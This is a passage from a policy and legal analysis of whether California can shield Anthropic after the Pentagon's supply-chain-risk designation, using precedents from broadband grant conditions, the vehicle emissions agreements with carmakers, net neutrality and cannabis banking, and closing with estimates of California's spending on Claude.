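States might also struggle to get a court to hear these arguments. Under the statute, challenges go to the federal trial court in Washington, which must uphold NTIA's decisions unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. A state could reply that a condition Congress never authorised is not a decision under the statute, or it could bring a constitutional claim, which courts are reluctant to bar.

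No state appears to have sued over the clause, perhaps because there is no condition to challenge yet. Shortly before its March 11 deadline, NTIA postponed its guidance so that it could review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it announced a new round of network building and left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). States received their lists of possible locations for that round in November, according to Neenan's *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (2026). NTIA does not appear to have published any terms on AI laws.

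The delay also holds up money for states that have passed no AI laws. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that Republican senators from Maine and Louisiana joined Democrats in September to press for the guidance. That could make the clause politically harder to carry out.

A less noticed instruction in the order may hold up better in court. It told every agency to consider whether it could give discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law, or that agree not to enforce one while they receive the money. Agencies have more freedom with such grants, as the police-hiring case showed, but they would still need some authority from Congress and a reason connected to the grant.

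Both instructions are about AI laws, so SB 53 is much more exposed than California's purchase of Claude.

### Concessions before a ruling

Some governments gave in before any court had decided whether the federal threat was lawful. Miami-Dade County had limited how often its jails held people at immigration agents' request. The day after Trump's January 2017 order, Mayor Carlos Giménez told the jails to honour all such requests. The county was expecting about $355 million in federal funds that year. Judge Orrick blocked Trump's order three months later.

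Louisville made a similar choice in July 2025, when it agreed to give immigration agents 48 hours' notice before releasing people from its jail. The Justice Department had threatened the city over its policy. Mayor Craig Greenberg also feared large immigration raids, so it is hard to say how much of his decision was about money.

The broadband programme has also produced concessions, even though NTIA has not defined what counts as an onerous AI law. Louisiana legislators halted AI bills after the White House threatened the state's funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. Tasha Boerner, a California legislator, had earlier dropped a bill to require cheap internet plans because she believed NTIA's new rules put $1.86 billion at risk. An unpublished condition can be effective partly because legislators can't tell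 which bills are safe and states have nothing definite to challenge in court.

California instead accepted its $1.4 billion for networks in November 2026 but disputed the terms. Those terms would stop it from enforcing any rules that affect broadband prices, as well as its net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The advocacy group Public Knowledge estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040 (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). The state's utilities commission wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague, which is essentially the *Pennhurst* argument, and that they did not override state law.

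*NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave the letter little weight. California may get the money and keep its laws this way, but if it enforces those laws, NTIA could try to stop payments or recover money already paid. The state would then have to defend its reading of the terms after promising the money to internet companies.

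### Two conditions on buying from a designated vendor

Suppose Congress barred the use of federal grant money to buy products from an AI vendor under a supply-chain risk designation. A court would almost certainly uphold this as a condition on the states, because it would be clear, come from Congress, and control only how states spend federal money. The health department described earlier could keep every grant by paying the federal share of its $400,000 Claude bill itself.

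Complying might still be awkward. An employee could use Claude for both federally funded disease tracking and state-funded restaurant inspections. The department would have to show that no grant paid for any of that employee's subscription, and might have to repay money if an auditor disagreed. It could reasonably decide to buy another company's model for everyone, and Anthropic would then lose the whole $400,000 because of the condition.

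The US Department of Health and Human Services would have a weaker case if it imposed the same condition without Congress, especially on formula grants. Anthropic could also challenge either version itself, for example by arguing that the government was punishing its speech. If Anthropic won, the state could use grant money for Claude again without having sued.

If Congress put all of a state's grants at risk whenever any state agency bought from the vendor, even with the state's own money, a court would very likely strike the condition down. California receives roughly $170 billion a year in federal funds, more than a third of its total spending and over three times the share that the Court found coercive in *NFIB*. Most of that money has nothing to do with office software. Washington could argue that a dangerous AI model in one agency threatens the federal systems connected to it, but that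 would not explain why the state should lose money for school lunches or bridges. A federal agency that tried to impose the condition without Congress would lose even more easily.

California might comply anyway while the case was in court, because few governors would risk even a short interruption in Medicaid payments to keep one software supplier. A state that cancels Claude can buy a similar product from another company, whereas a city that changes its immigration policy gives up something many of its voters care about.

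Congress could avoid most of the legal trouble with a smaller condition, such as withholding 5% of a state's cybersecurity grants if the state used a designated vendor's model on any network connected to federal systems. This would affect purchases made with the state's own money, but the loss would be small and the link to the grant would be clear, much as in *Dole*. The state could choose between giving up the 5% and replacing Claude with another model on those networks.

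## Vehicle emissions: carmakers between California and Washington

The closest precedent for Anthropic's dispute comes from the vehicle industry, where companies twice made commitments to California that the Trump administration opposed. A group of carmakers kept theirs through the end of Trump's first term, but the largest truck makers disowned a similar promise in 2025, two months after Congress acted against the rules behind it.

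### The Clean Air Act waiver

The Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles. Congress made an exception for California, which had severe smog and had begun regulating car exhaust before the federal government did. California adopts a standard and then asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California was arbitrary in judging its standards at least as protective overall as the federal ones, that California does not need its own standards to deal with "compelling and extraordinary" conditions, or that manufacturers could not feasibly meet them.

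Since 1977 other states have been free to copy California's standards, though they may not write their own. A manufacturer therefore faces at most two sets of rules, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California explained in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025). By 2019 a dozen states had copied California, and together they and California made up roughly a third of the US car market. California has received more than 75 waivers, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

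### The 2019 agreement

Obama-era rules required new cars to become about 5% more efficient each year. In 2018 the Trump administration proposed freezing the standards at their 2020 level and withdrawing California's waiver for greenhouse gases. Carmakers had asked for looser rules, but they now faced years of lawsuits and might have to build different cars for different states.

On July 25, 2019, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW announced a compromise with the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The companies would cut their vehicles' average emissions by 3.7% a year through model year 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Major Automakers Negotiate Emissions Agreement-in-Principle with California*. Extra credits for electric cars could supply up to one percentage point of each year's cut. Over five years, the cuts would total about 17%, compared with about 23% under the Obama administration's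 standards and 7% under the 1.5% annual cuts that the Trump administration eventually required.

The companies agreed to meet these terms nationwide and not to contest California's authority. In return, California gave them an extra year and more flexibility to meet its greenhouse gas targets, IVN reported. The four companies accounted for 30% of US car sales, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *California Strikes Deal with Four Automakers* (2019). They also had a commercial reason to sign. In a joint statement quoted in Sustainable Brands' *Automakers, California Reach Landmark Agreement on Clean Emission Standards*, they said the deal would let them satisfy both governments "with a single national fleet".

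A White House spokesman replied that "the federal government, not a single state, should set this standard", according to American Machinist. This is close to the argument the government later made about Anthropic. Voters across the country had elected a president who wanted looser rules, but one state and four companies had agreed on different rules for cars sold nationwide.

A month after the announcement, the Justice Department opened an inquiry into whether the carmakers had agreed among themselves what to sell, which can violate antitrust law. The carmakers could answer that they had negotiated with a state regulator, which antitrust law generally allows. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. That June, John Elias, a career official in its antitrust division, told Congress that political appointees had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump attacked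 the carmakers on Twitter. The head of the division had defended it as ordinary law enforcement.

The inquiry may still have discouraged other companies. The New York Times had reported in August 2019 that Mercedes-Benz was preparing to join the agreement, but it never did. Volvo was the only company that joined later.

In September 2019 the administration revoked the waiver for California's greenhouse gas and electric car rules. California sued and also turned the 2019 announcement into signed contracts with carmakers. Autoblog (2020) reported in August that the agreements were final and binding. The California Air Resources Board's *Settlement Agreement* (2020) with BMW describes the contract as a way for both sides to reduce their risks and avoid a legal fight over the state's authority. California could therefore argue that the companies owed it cleaner cars under the contracts even if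 it lost the waiver case.

The companies' commitments had now outlasted both the inquiry and the revocation. But the federal government had never made it illegal to build a cleaner car than federal rules required. Ford could keep its promise to California without breaking any federal rule or losing a customer, and at most it gave up the savings from meeting only the federal standards. Joe Biden also became president only five months after the companies signed. His EPA tightened the federal standards in December 2021 and restored the waiver in March 2022, so no court had to decide whether California could have enforced the contracts against an unwilling carmaker.

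### General Motors and California's purchasing rule

In October 2019 other carmakers, including General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler, asked to join the lawsuit over the waiver on Washington's side. They wanted one national standard and thought only the federal government could set it.

California responded by announcing in November 2019 that, from January 2020, state agencies would buy vehicles only from manufacturers that recognised CARB's authority and had committed to stringent emission cuts. Between 2016 and 2018 the state had bought vehicles worth $58.6 million from General Motors, $55.8 million from Fiat Chrysler and $10.6 million from Toyota. The General Motors purchases averaged about $20 million a year, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the company's revenue.

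No carmaker appears to have challenged the rule in court. The Ninth Circuit had held in 2007 that the Clean Air Act does not stop a California government body from choosing cleaner vehicles for its own fleet, because it is then acting as a market participant. The 2019 rule was harder to defend on that ground, since it excluded even a company's cleanest electric car if the company opposed the state's position in a legal dispute. That resembles the Wisconsin blacklist that the Supreme Court struck down in *Gould*.

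General Motors held out for a year before withdrawing from the lawsuit on November 23, 2020, about two weeks after news organisations called the election for Biden. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, urged other carmakers to follow and wrote that Biden, California and General Motors now shared the goal of moving to electric cars. Days before withdrawing, the company had announced that it would spend $27 billion on electric and self-driving vehicles by 2025. Toyota and Fiat Chrysler left the lawsuit in February 2021.

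The timing suggests that the election mattered much more than California's fleet purchases, though the purchasing rule may have had some effect later. General Motors formally recognised California's authority in January 2022 and Toyota did so that August, which made both eligible to sell to the state again. By then the federal government agreed with California, so they gave up little by recognising it. Recognition also did not bind them for long. In 2025 both companies lobbied for relief from California's rules (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*), and Congress then took away the state's authority to end sales of petrol cars after 2035.

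### Congress's resolutions of 2025

California had a good record of defending the waiver in court. Ohio and other states challenged its restoration, arguing partly that Congress could not give California a power it denied them. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2024, as FreightWaves reported in *Court upholds EPA's ability to grant environmental waivers to California*. The ruling was of little use to California once Congress itself wanted to end the waivers.

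Congress used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it repeal a recent federal regulation by a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. After a repeal, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. In February and March 2025 the EPA sent Congress three Biden-era waivers for California's phase-out of new petrol cars by 2035, its quotas for zero-emission trucks, and its limits on smog-causing nitrogen oxides from heavy engines.

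The EPA had written in each waiver that the act did not apply, because a waiver is not a rule. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on this question, and the Senate parliamentarian agreed. Both houses passed the resolutions anyway, and Trump signed them on June 12, 2025, four months after the EPA announced its plan.

California and ten other states sued the same day. They argued that the EPA's relabelling of the waivers was a pretext and that Congress had never used the act this way before, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. The best federal reply is that the label hardly matters because both houses passed the same text and the president signed it, as the Constitution requires for a law. On this view, if the Senate broke its own procedures, that is for senators to resolve. The act also bars courts from reviewing any "determination,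 finding, action, or omission" under it, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, argued that courts could not hear the states' claim.

At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam said an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling on the act posed "a significant challenge" to some of the states' claims, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. He also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted, as Vadum reported in *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* (2026). The case was still pending in November.

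According to a court filing published by Earthjustice, an environmental law group, the EPA tried the same method again on June 12, 2026, sending Congress four more waivers dating from 2009 to 2024, and reclassified two more in July. This time California went to court before Congress voted. On September 2 Judge Beryl Howell ordered the EPA to undo the June referral as far as it could, writing that the agency had asked her to "engage in Orwellian doublethink". The administration appealed, and senior Republican senators backed the appeal on November 4, arguing that Howell had intruded on Congress's control of its own procedures, but by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*.

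California has so far done much better against a federal agency than against a signed act of Congress. Its 2019 agreements with carmakers could not help against the act, because they ran only to model year 2026 and the car waiver California lost was for later years.

### The Clean Truck Partnership

California had tried to prepare for losing its waivers by making a deal with truck makers. In July 2023 CARB signed the Clean Truck Partnership with ten manufacturers and their trade association. CARB promised to give manufacturers more time to meet new rules and to align its nitrogen oxide limits more closely with federal ones. The manufacturers promised to meet California's standards "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation" over the waivers or over CARB's authority. They also agreed not to challenge the waivers or support anyone else who did. The contract included a requirement that all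 new trucks sold in California be zero-emission from model year 2036, for which California never obtained a waiver. The contract set no general penalty for breaking it.

Four of the signatories were Daimler Truck, International, PACCAR and Volvo Group, which is separate from the carmaker Volvo. In 2025 they went to court to argue that the partnership violated the Clean Air Act and the Supremacy Clause, according to Transport Topics' *Truck OEMs Score Win Over CARB in Clean Trucks Lawsuit*.

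On August 7, 2025, the Justice Department sent letters telling three of them that the partnership was unlawful and that they must "immediately cease and desist" from complying with it. The letters mentioned no penalty. Three days later all four companies told the Federal Trade Commission, which had been investigating the partnership under antitrust law, that the deal had become unenforceable when Trump signed the resolutions. The commission closed its inquiry. On August 11 the companies sued CARB, describing themselves as "caught in the crossfire" between two governments, and the Justice Department soon joined the case on their side.

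California then partly relented. In guidance dated August 25, it let manufacturers sell trucks that met only the federal standards, though CARB reserved the right to enforce its own rules later if a court threw out the resolutions. The guidance helped the state in court, where Judge Dena Coggins declined to block the regulations themselves because companies no longer had to follow them and later penalties were speculative.

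But on October 27 CARB sued the four companies in state court for breach of contract. E&E News reported in *California sues truck-makers for breaching zero-emission sales agreement* that the state had a better chance there than in federal court. CARB asked the court to make the companies carry out the deal or, failing that, pay damages, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

The lawsuit backfired within four days. CARB had been telling Coggins that the companies faced no harm from a deal they had already disowned, and she wrote that the lawsuit made this argument unconvincing. On October 31 she barred California from enforcing the partnership while the case before her continued. The Clean Air Act forbids a state even to "attempt to enforce" an emission standard without a waiver, and CARB was asking a court to impose the 2036 requirement, which had never received one. Her preliminary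 order found "serious questions" about whether federal law displaced the partnership but did not finally decide them. It specifically barred the state from seeking a court order to make the companies perform the contract, but said less about damages.

Coggins left in place Newsom's June 2025 order, which told state agencies to favour compliant manufacturers in purchasing, funding and incentives. Nobody had yet lost anything because of the order.

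The federal government and the truck makers asked for a final judgment in April 2026, and California asked for one in its own favour in June. The Climate Litigation Database's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. California Air Resources Board* had listed no ruling by mid-November. The United States also joined a business group's separate suit against the partnership, according to Mealey's *California Federal Judge Grants U.S. Intervention In Clean Trucks Suit* (2026).

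The partnership is the better test of whether a commitment to a state can survive determined federal opposition, because the parties wrote it to outlast the waivers. The result so far is discouraging for California, though the truck makers were never enthusiastic. Their trade association had sued CARB over the nitrogen oxide rules in 2022, and they signed partly to get more time. The other six manufacturers did not join the later lawsuit, but it is unclear how many still intend to keep the commitment.

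### How far the comparison with AI goes

No federal statute gives California a special role in regulating AI, as the Clean Air Act does for car emissions. But while California needs a waiver from the EPA for its car emissions rules, its AI laws need no federal permission, so a president has no waiver to revoke. Congress also can't use the Congressional Review Act against a state law. Congress would have to pass an ordinary statute, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. California's authority over AI is therefore harder to remove quickly than its authority over car emissions, although it would have less legal protection if Congress did act.

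If California paid Anthropic to keep its two limits, the Justice Department could call the contract disguised regulation, as it did with the truck makers' agreement. But because no federal statute bans state AI standards, the department would have to rely on intergovernmental immunity or military procurement law.

At present California has no such promise to enforce, whereas Ford owed its emission cuts to the state under a contract.

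Carmakers could not ignore California and the states that followed it, because residents of those states bought about a third of the country's cars. The California government's own fleet accounted for a tiny part of those purchases, and the state's boycott of General Motors had no visible effect on the company for a year. Buying Claude for state employees likewise relies on the government's own purchasing. California also has a large private market for AI, but its frontier AI law does not use that market to protect limits on military use.

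Washington regulated carmakers but bought few of their cars, so it could loosen the rules without taking away Ford's customers. In the Anthropic dispute, Washington is the customer that wants the limits removed, so Anthropic has more to lose by holding out than Ford did.

A carmaker decides years in advance which engines and factories it will need. In 2019, a company planning its 2026 models had to allow for at least one more presidential election, so a deal with California was a reasonable hedge against a change of administration. Once the company had paid for the new designs, abandoning them would have wasted much of the money.

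An AI vendor can rewrite a usage policy in a day. Retraining a model to remove a built-in restriction takes longer, but still far less time than redesigning a car. Anthropic could accept the Pentagon's terms now and restore its limits under the next president, with some damage to its reputation. Because AI vendors can reverse course faster than carmakers, it is easier for them to give in, and harder for a state to rely on sunk costs to make them keep their commitments.

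Both vehicle agreements drew antitrust inquiries because several competitors had signed similar terms. Anthropic doesn't face that problem because it set its limits alone. If California persuaded OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to adopt the same limits, the Pentagon would have fewer alternative suppliers, but federal antitrust officials would have an obvious reason to investigate. The carmakers' inquiry ended without action, while the truck makers gave the Federal Trade Commission written assurances that they no longer considered themselves bound. A group of AI vendors might give similar assurances if keeping their agreement had become expensive anyway.

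## Net neutrality and cannabis: what state protection did for private firms

California needed a federal waiver for its car rules, and Congress took it away. On net neutrality and cannabis, states went against federal policy without needing federal permission, and most of what they did has lasted. Internet providers could obey the state rules at no risk from the federal government, but cannabis businesses with valid state licences still struggled to open bank accounts.

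### The repeal of net neutrality and the states' response

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites and apps. They also stop providers from charging websites for faster delivery.

The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 and voted to repeal them in December 2017, after a change of president. The repeal order also tried to preempt any state or local measure that would bring back the old rules or set stricter ones.

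Two governors responded within weeks through state purchasing. Steve Bullock of Montana signed the first order, the *Executive Order Providing for Internet Neutrality Principles in State Procurement*, in January 2018. Providers that wanted a state contract after July 1 could not block, slow or charge to prioritize traffic for "any consumer in the State of Montana". State and local governments there had about $50 million in contracts with companies such as Verizon and AT&T, according to the Benton Institute's *Montana governor's order requires net neutrality for companies seeking state contracts*. Two days later, Andrew Cuomo of New York signed *Executive Order No. 175*, which required a binding neutrality agreement in every state internet contract signed or renewed from March 1.

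Montana's order was legally riskier than New York's because it covered a provider's service to every household in the state, while New York's dealt mainly with the service the state itself bought. A state has a market participant's freedom only in its own purchases, which is why Alaska's timber condition failed. Bullock's lawyers seem to have seen the problem, because the order's preamble ties neutrality for everyone to the quality of the state's own service and cites residents' need for the internet to reach government services. No court appears to have decided whether either order was lawful.

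It is also hard to tell whether the orders changed anything. According to both preambles, many providers had already publicly promised to stay neutral, so signing a state contract may have required nothing new of them.

California instead passed a law, SB 822, that applied to every company selling broadband to Californians, whether or not it did business with the state. Governor Jerry Brown signed it in September 2018, and the Justice Department sued within hours. California agreed not to enforce the law until a court had ruled on the FCC's repeal, and enforcement could not start until 2021. The state eventually won, but federal opposition had delayed enforcement for more than two years.

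Once California could enforce SB 822, AT&T dropped a scheme that let companies pay to keep their content from counting against customers' data limits. AT&T ended the scheme nationwide, explaining that the internet does not follow state borders. There is no comparable sign that Montana's contracts changed a provider's behaviour. A company can also respond to a state law by leaving. When New York began enforcing a law on cheap internet plans for poorer households in January 2025, AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service in the state.

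### Why the FCC could not stop the states

Under the Communications Act, the FCC can regulate a "telecommunications service", such as a telephone line, quite heavily, but has little power over an "information service". To repeal net neutrality, the FCC moved broadband from the first category to the second, and so gave up its own power to impose the rules.

In *Mozilla v FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules but, by two votes to one, struck down its ban on state rules. The majority held that where the FCC has no authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The FCC had cited a line in federal law about keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", but the court said this was a statement of policy that gave the agency no power.

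The dissenting judge feared that the strictest state would set the rules for everyone. The majority answered that the FCC could still argue that a particular state law conflicted with its order. For that reason, the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Administrative Law Recent Case* concluded that the court had merely put off the real question.

The industry made that argument against SB 822, and a unanimous Ninth Circuit rejected it in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022). The judges compared two Supreme Court cases. In the first, from 1978, Washington State could not ban large oil tankers from Puget Sound because the federal government had the power to ban them and had decided not to. In the second, from 1986, the FCC tried to override the accounting methods that states used to set local telephone rates, and lost because Congress had given it no power over those rates. The Ninth Circuit thought broadband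 now resembled the telephone case.

Eighteen states and the District of Columbia filed a brief for California, but no state appears to have filed one for Anthropic. Several states had a stake in SB 822 because they had similar laws or wanted them. The ruling binds federal courts in Washington and Oregon, which have their own neutrality laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022).

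The Biden administration's FCC restored the federal rules in 2024, and the providers sued again. Earlier courts had deferred to whichever reading of the statute the agency currently preferred. In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), three Sixth Circuit judges held that broadband is an information service on the best reading of the statute, so the FCC had no power to impose neutrality. The ruling struck down the federal rules but left state neutrality laws in effect, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reported. It also made it harder for a future FCC to override those laws, because the agency would first need authority that the Sixth Circuit found Congress had never given it.

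The Eighth Circuit has ruled differently from the Ninth. In 2007 and 2018, it held that state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of leaving such services alone, as *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services*, published by the conservative Federalist Society, points out. Both cases concerned telephone calls over the internet. The *Mozilla* majority noted that the Eighth Circuit did not consider in 2007 whether Congress had given the FCC the power to preempt. When the Supreme Court declined to review the 2018 decision, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted that a policy of not regulating counts as "law" under the Supremacy Clause. A state in the Eighth Circuit, such as Minnesota, still has less certainty than California.

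### A federal government that declines to regulate AI

The net neutrality rulings fit the Trump administration's position on AI well because no federal agency has general authority over the safety of AI models. If the Commerce Department announced that developers should be free of safety rules, California could cite *Mozilla* and keep enforcing SB 53. An agency with authority over part of the subject, as the FTC has over deception, could at most preempt state law within that part.

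The principle restrains agencies, though, and not Congress. Congress can decide that nobody should regulate something, as it did with airline fares.

A new federal AI agency could also weaken the states' position without issuing any rules. Suppose Congress let it require safety tests before a model's release, and the agency studied the question and decided that tests weren't worth the cost. That would be much more like the tanker case, and a developer could argue that the decision preempted California's own testing requirement. States that want room to act should therefore closely read any bill creating a federal regulator, even if they expect the regulator to be passive. A clause preserving state law would avoid most of the problem.

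None of this helps Anthropic much in its dispute with the Department of War. The department used its power over its own purchases, which it has never given up, so this is not a case where a federal agency declined to regulate.

The companies' position also differed, because Comcast could follow SB 822 and keep every federal contract it had. The FCC had stopped requiring neutrality but never punished anyone for practising it. The states were also regulating the providers against their wishes, not defending them. The record is good evidence that a state can keep a rule in force after the federal government drops it, but it offers very little evidence about whether a state can protect a company that the federal government is trying to hurt. Even the rule is not fully safe, since the broadband money California accepted in November 2026 came with terms against enforcing it.

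### Cannabis under two sets of laws

Cannabis businesses did face federal punishment. California legalised medical use in 1996. In 2002 federal agents came to Diane Monson's home and destroyed her six plants, although county officials had concluded that state law allowed them. She and another patient, Angel Raich, sued. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that following state law was no defence, because Congress could ban even cannabis that people grew at home and never sold. The Court reasoned that home growing as a whole could affect the national market.

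After *Raich*, the federal government could in theory have closed every cannabis shop in the country, but it lacked the staff. State and local police make nearly all cannabis arrests, and the anti-commandeering rule bars the federal government from ordering them to continue. When Colorado and Washington State legalised recreational use in 2012, federal officials had to choose between a very large enforcement effort and some accommodation with the states.

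In August 2013 Deputy Attorney General James Cole told federal prosecutors to focus cannabis enforcement on matters such as sales to children, criminal gangs and smuggling into other states. Under his memo, prosecutors left most state-regulated cannabis businesses alone, but the businesses gained no legal rights, and Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the memo in January 2018.

No wave of prosecutions followed, probably in part because of politics. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado, held up Justice Department nominees until President Trump assured him in April that the withdrawal would not affect Colorado's industry. The state's legal industry was large, and Gardner was willing to fight for it whatever his own views on the drug.

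Medical cannabis has firmer protection. Since December 2014, Congress has attached a rider to the Justice Department's budget that bars it from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. The rider has never covered recreational sales. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the department therefore could not prosecute people who had fully complied with those state laws. But the court warned that cannabis was still illegal under federal law, and that if Congress let the rider lapse, prosecutors could charge people for what they had done while it was in force. Congress has to renew the rider with each budget, and did so for the 2026 fiscal year.

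In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to speed up moving cannabis from Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs, to Schedule III. The main benefit for businesses is lower tax, because federal law denies ordinary deductions to sellers of Schedule I and II drugs. Rescheduling does not legalise state recreational markets, and a shop selling cannabis for recreation in 2026 was still committing a federal crime, more than a decade after the first such shops opened.

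### The banks

A bank that knowingly handles the proceeds of a federal crime risks a money-laundering charge, and federal regulators can take away its deposit insurance. In February 2014 the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, told banks how they could serve cannabis businesses. Banks had to monitor each customer closely and keep filing reports on it, even if it obeyed state law.

Most banks decided that serving the cannabis industry wasn't worth it. FinCEN counted 755 banks and credit unions serving the industry in September 2021, or roughly 8% of the country's total. Shops that couldn't find a bank or credit union had to pay their staff and taxes in cash, which made them targets for robbers. Card companies also avoided the industry. In July 2023, Mastercard told banks to stop allowing cannabis purchases on its debit cards.

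States tried to give cannabis businesses access to banking themselves. In 2014 Colorado chartered a credit union for the industry, Fourth Corner. To move money electronically, it needed an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, which refused. Fourth Corner sued, and got conditional approval in 2018 only after agreeing not to serve cannabis businesses. California considered creating a public bank, but a 2018 study for the state treasurer concluded that it was not feasible and would need around $1 billion in capital. In 2020 the state passed a law confirming that banks do not commit a crime under California law just by serving licensed cannabis businesses, but this was of limited use to banks worried about federal prosecution.

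Surprisingly, the number of institutions rose by more than 80% in the three and a half years after Sessions withdrew the Cole memo, in which prosecutors had promised restraint. FinCEN had counted only 411 in March 2018, two months after the withdrawal. The Treasury had left its own guidance in place, and banks may have cared less about what prosecutors intended than about having written instructions to show an examiner. More states were also legalising cannabis, which gave banks more customers to compete for.

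Despite all this, legal sales had reached roughly $30 billion a year by 2024. State protection clearly helped these businesses a lot by giving them a legal local market, where customers didn't need federal permission to buy. But the federal government never seriously tried to shut the industry down after 2013, so nobody knows how well state licences would have protected it from a determined campaign. Such a campaign would have had to reach thousands of small businesses, whereas the Department of War had to deal with only one company.

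### Defence contractors that dropped Claude

Defence contractors faced a choice somewhat like the banks'. Each could keep working with Anthropic and risk trouble with the federal government, or switch to another supplier at modest cost.

On February 25, two days before Hegseth's deadline, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Boeing's defence unit had no active contracts with Anthropic. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Lockheed said it would follow the president's and the department's direction and look to other suppliers. Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any single model. It gets nearly three-quarters of its sales from the US government, so California could not have bought enough from it to make resisting worthwhile.

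Smaller companies moved just as fast. Within days of the blacklisting, Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of J2 Ventures, said that ten of the defence start-ups it invests in had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes him as saying that companies with large defence contracts "are very strict in their interpretation of the requirements". The ten start-ups acted early but were not obviously overcautious, because the designation covers defence work. Harstrick did not say that they had stopped using Claude for other work.

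Few of these companies waited to find out whether the ban was lawful. According to TelecomLive's *Defense contractors, like Lockheed, seen removing Anthropic’s AI after Trump ban*, lawyers expected contractors, who wanted a share of the Pentagon's budget, to remove Claude even though the ban might fail in court. Waiting would not have helped much, because the two courts took about six months to rule on the designations and then reached opposite results.

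Outside defence, the evidence is mixed. Three deals fell through soon after the blacklisting, and other potential partners delayed talks, according to Lin's findings in PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*. But Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Major partners and business customers said in mid-March that they weren't changing their contracts, according to Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also reported more than a million new Claude users a day in the week of the formal designation, many of whom apparently sympathised with its stand.

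The companies that spoke to Axios may not be representative, since a company quietly looking for another supplier had little reason to tell a reporter. Lin's injunction nine days later also removed much of the risk of staying with Anthropic. Still, Anthropic lost far fewer business partners than a typical cannabis shop did.

The most likely reason is that the federal threat was narrower. Every dollar in a cannabis shop's account comes from a federal crime, so a bank cannot serve just the lawful part of the business. Microsoft, by contrast, could keep Claude out of its defence work and sell it to everyone else. Anthropic's chief executive told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026) that the department's letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of its contracts.

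The wider ban in Hegseth's original post, which the government did not defend in court, would have removed that option. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic relies on such companies for the computing power that runs Claude. If they had obeyed the post literally, Anthropic would have been in a worse position than a cannabis shop without a bank, which can still take cash. California could not have replaced the lost data centres, just as Colorado could not provide an account at the Federal Reserve.

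## Whether state protection changes what vendors and governments do

A state that cannot replace everything a blacklisted vendor loses might still affect the dispute if its help made the vendor readier to refuse, or made Washington less eager to punish it. The argument that state protection works has three steps:

1. States can offer a vendor enough revenue or public approval to matter.
2. Vendors take this into account when they decide whether to keep a safety commitment.
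3. The federal government then moderates its demands, or pays a higher price for insisting on them.

### What California might spend on Claude

The number of seats and the list price are not public, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The one below is based on 240,000 state employees, roughly the state workforce outside the public universities. The share of staff with a seat and the list prices are guesses. Only the 50% discount comes from the agreement.

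| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| State employees | 240,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Share with a paid seat | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| List price per seat per month | $20 | $40 | $100 |
| Price after the 50% discount | $10 | $20 | $50 |
| Anthropic's revenue per year | $1.4 million | $14.4 million | $144 million |

The high case is very unlikely because it includes a Claude seat for every prison guard and road worker. The California Governor's Office says Claude is "available to all state employees", but each department decides whether to pay for it.

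Cities and counties get the same discount. If they employ 700,000 people between them (another assumption), the middle case adds $42 million a year, for a total of about $56 million. These figures exclude charges beyond the seat price for heavy use, such as scanning large amounts of code. But governments sometimes pay almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, got Claude for all three branches of the federal government for $1, according to GSA (2025).

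The Department of War's contract was worth at most $100 million a year, so California's state agencies would replace about a seventh of it in the middle case. If every state and its local governments bought Claude at the same rate per resident, they would spend roughly $490 million a year, several times the value of the lost contract. Few states have shown any sign of trying to replace it.

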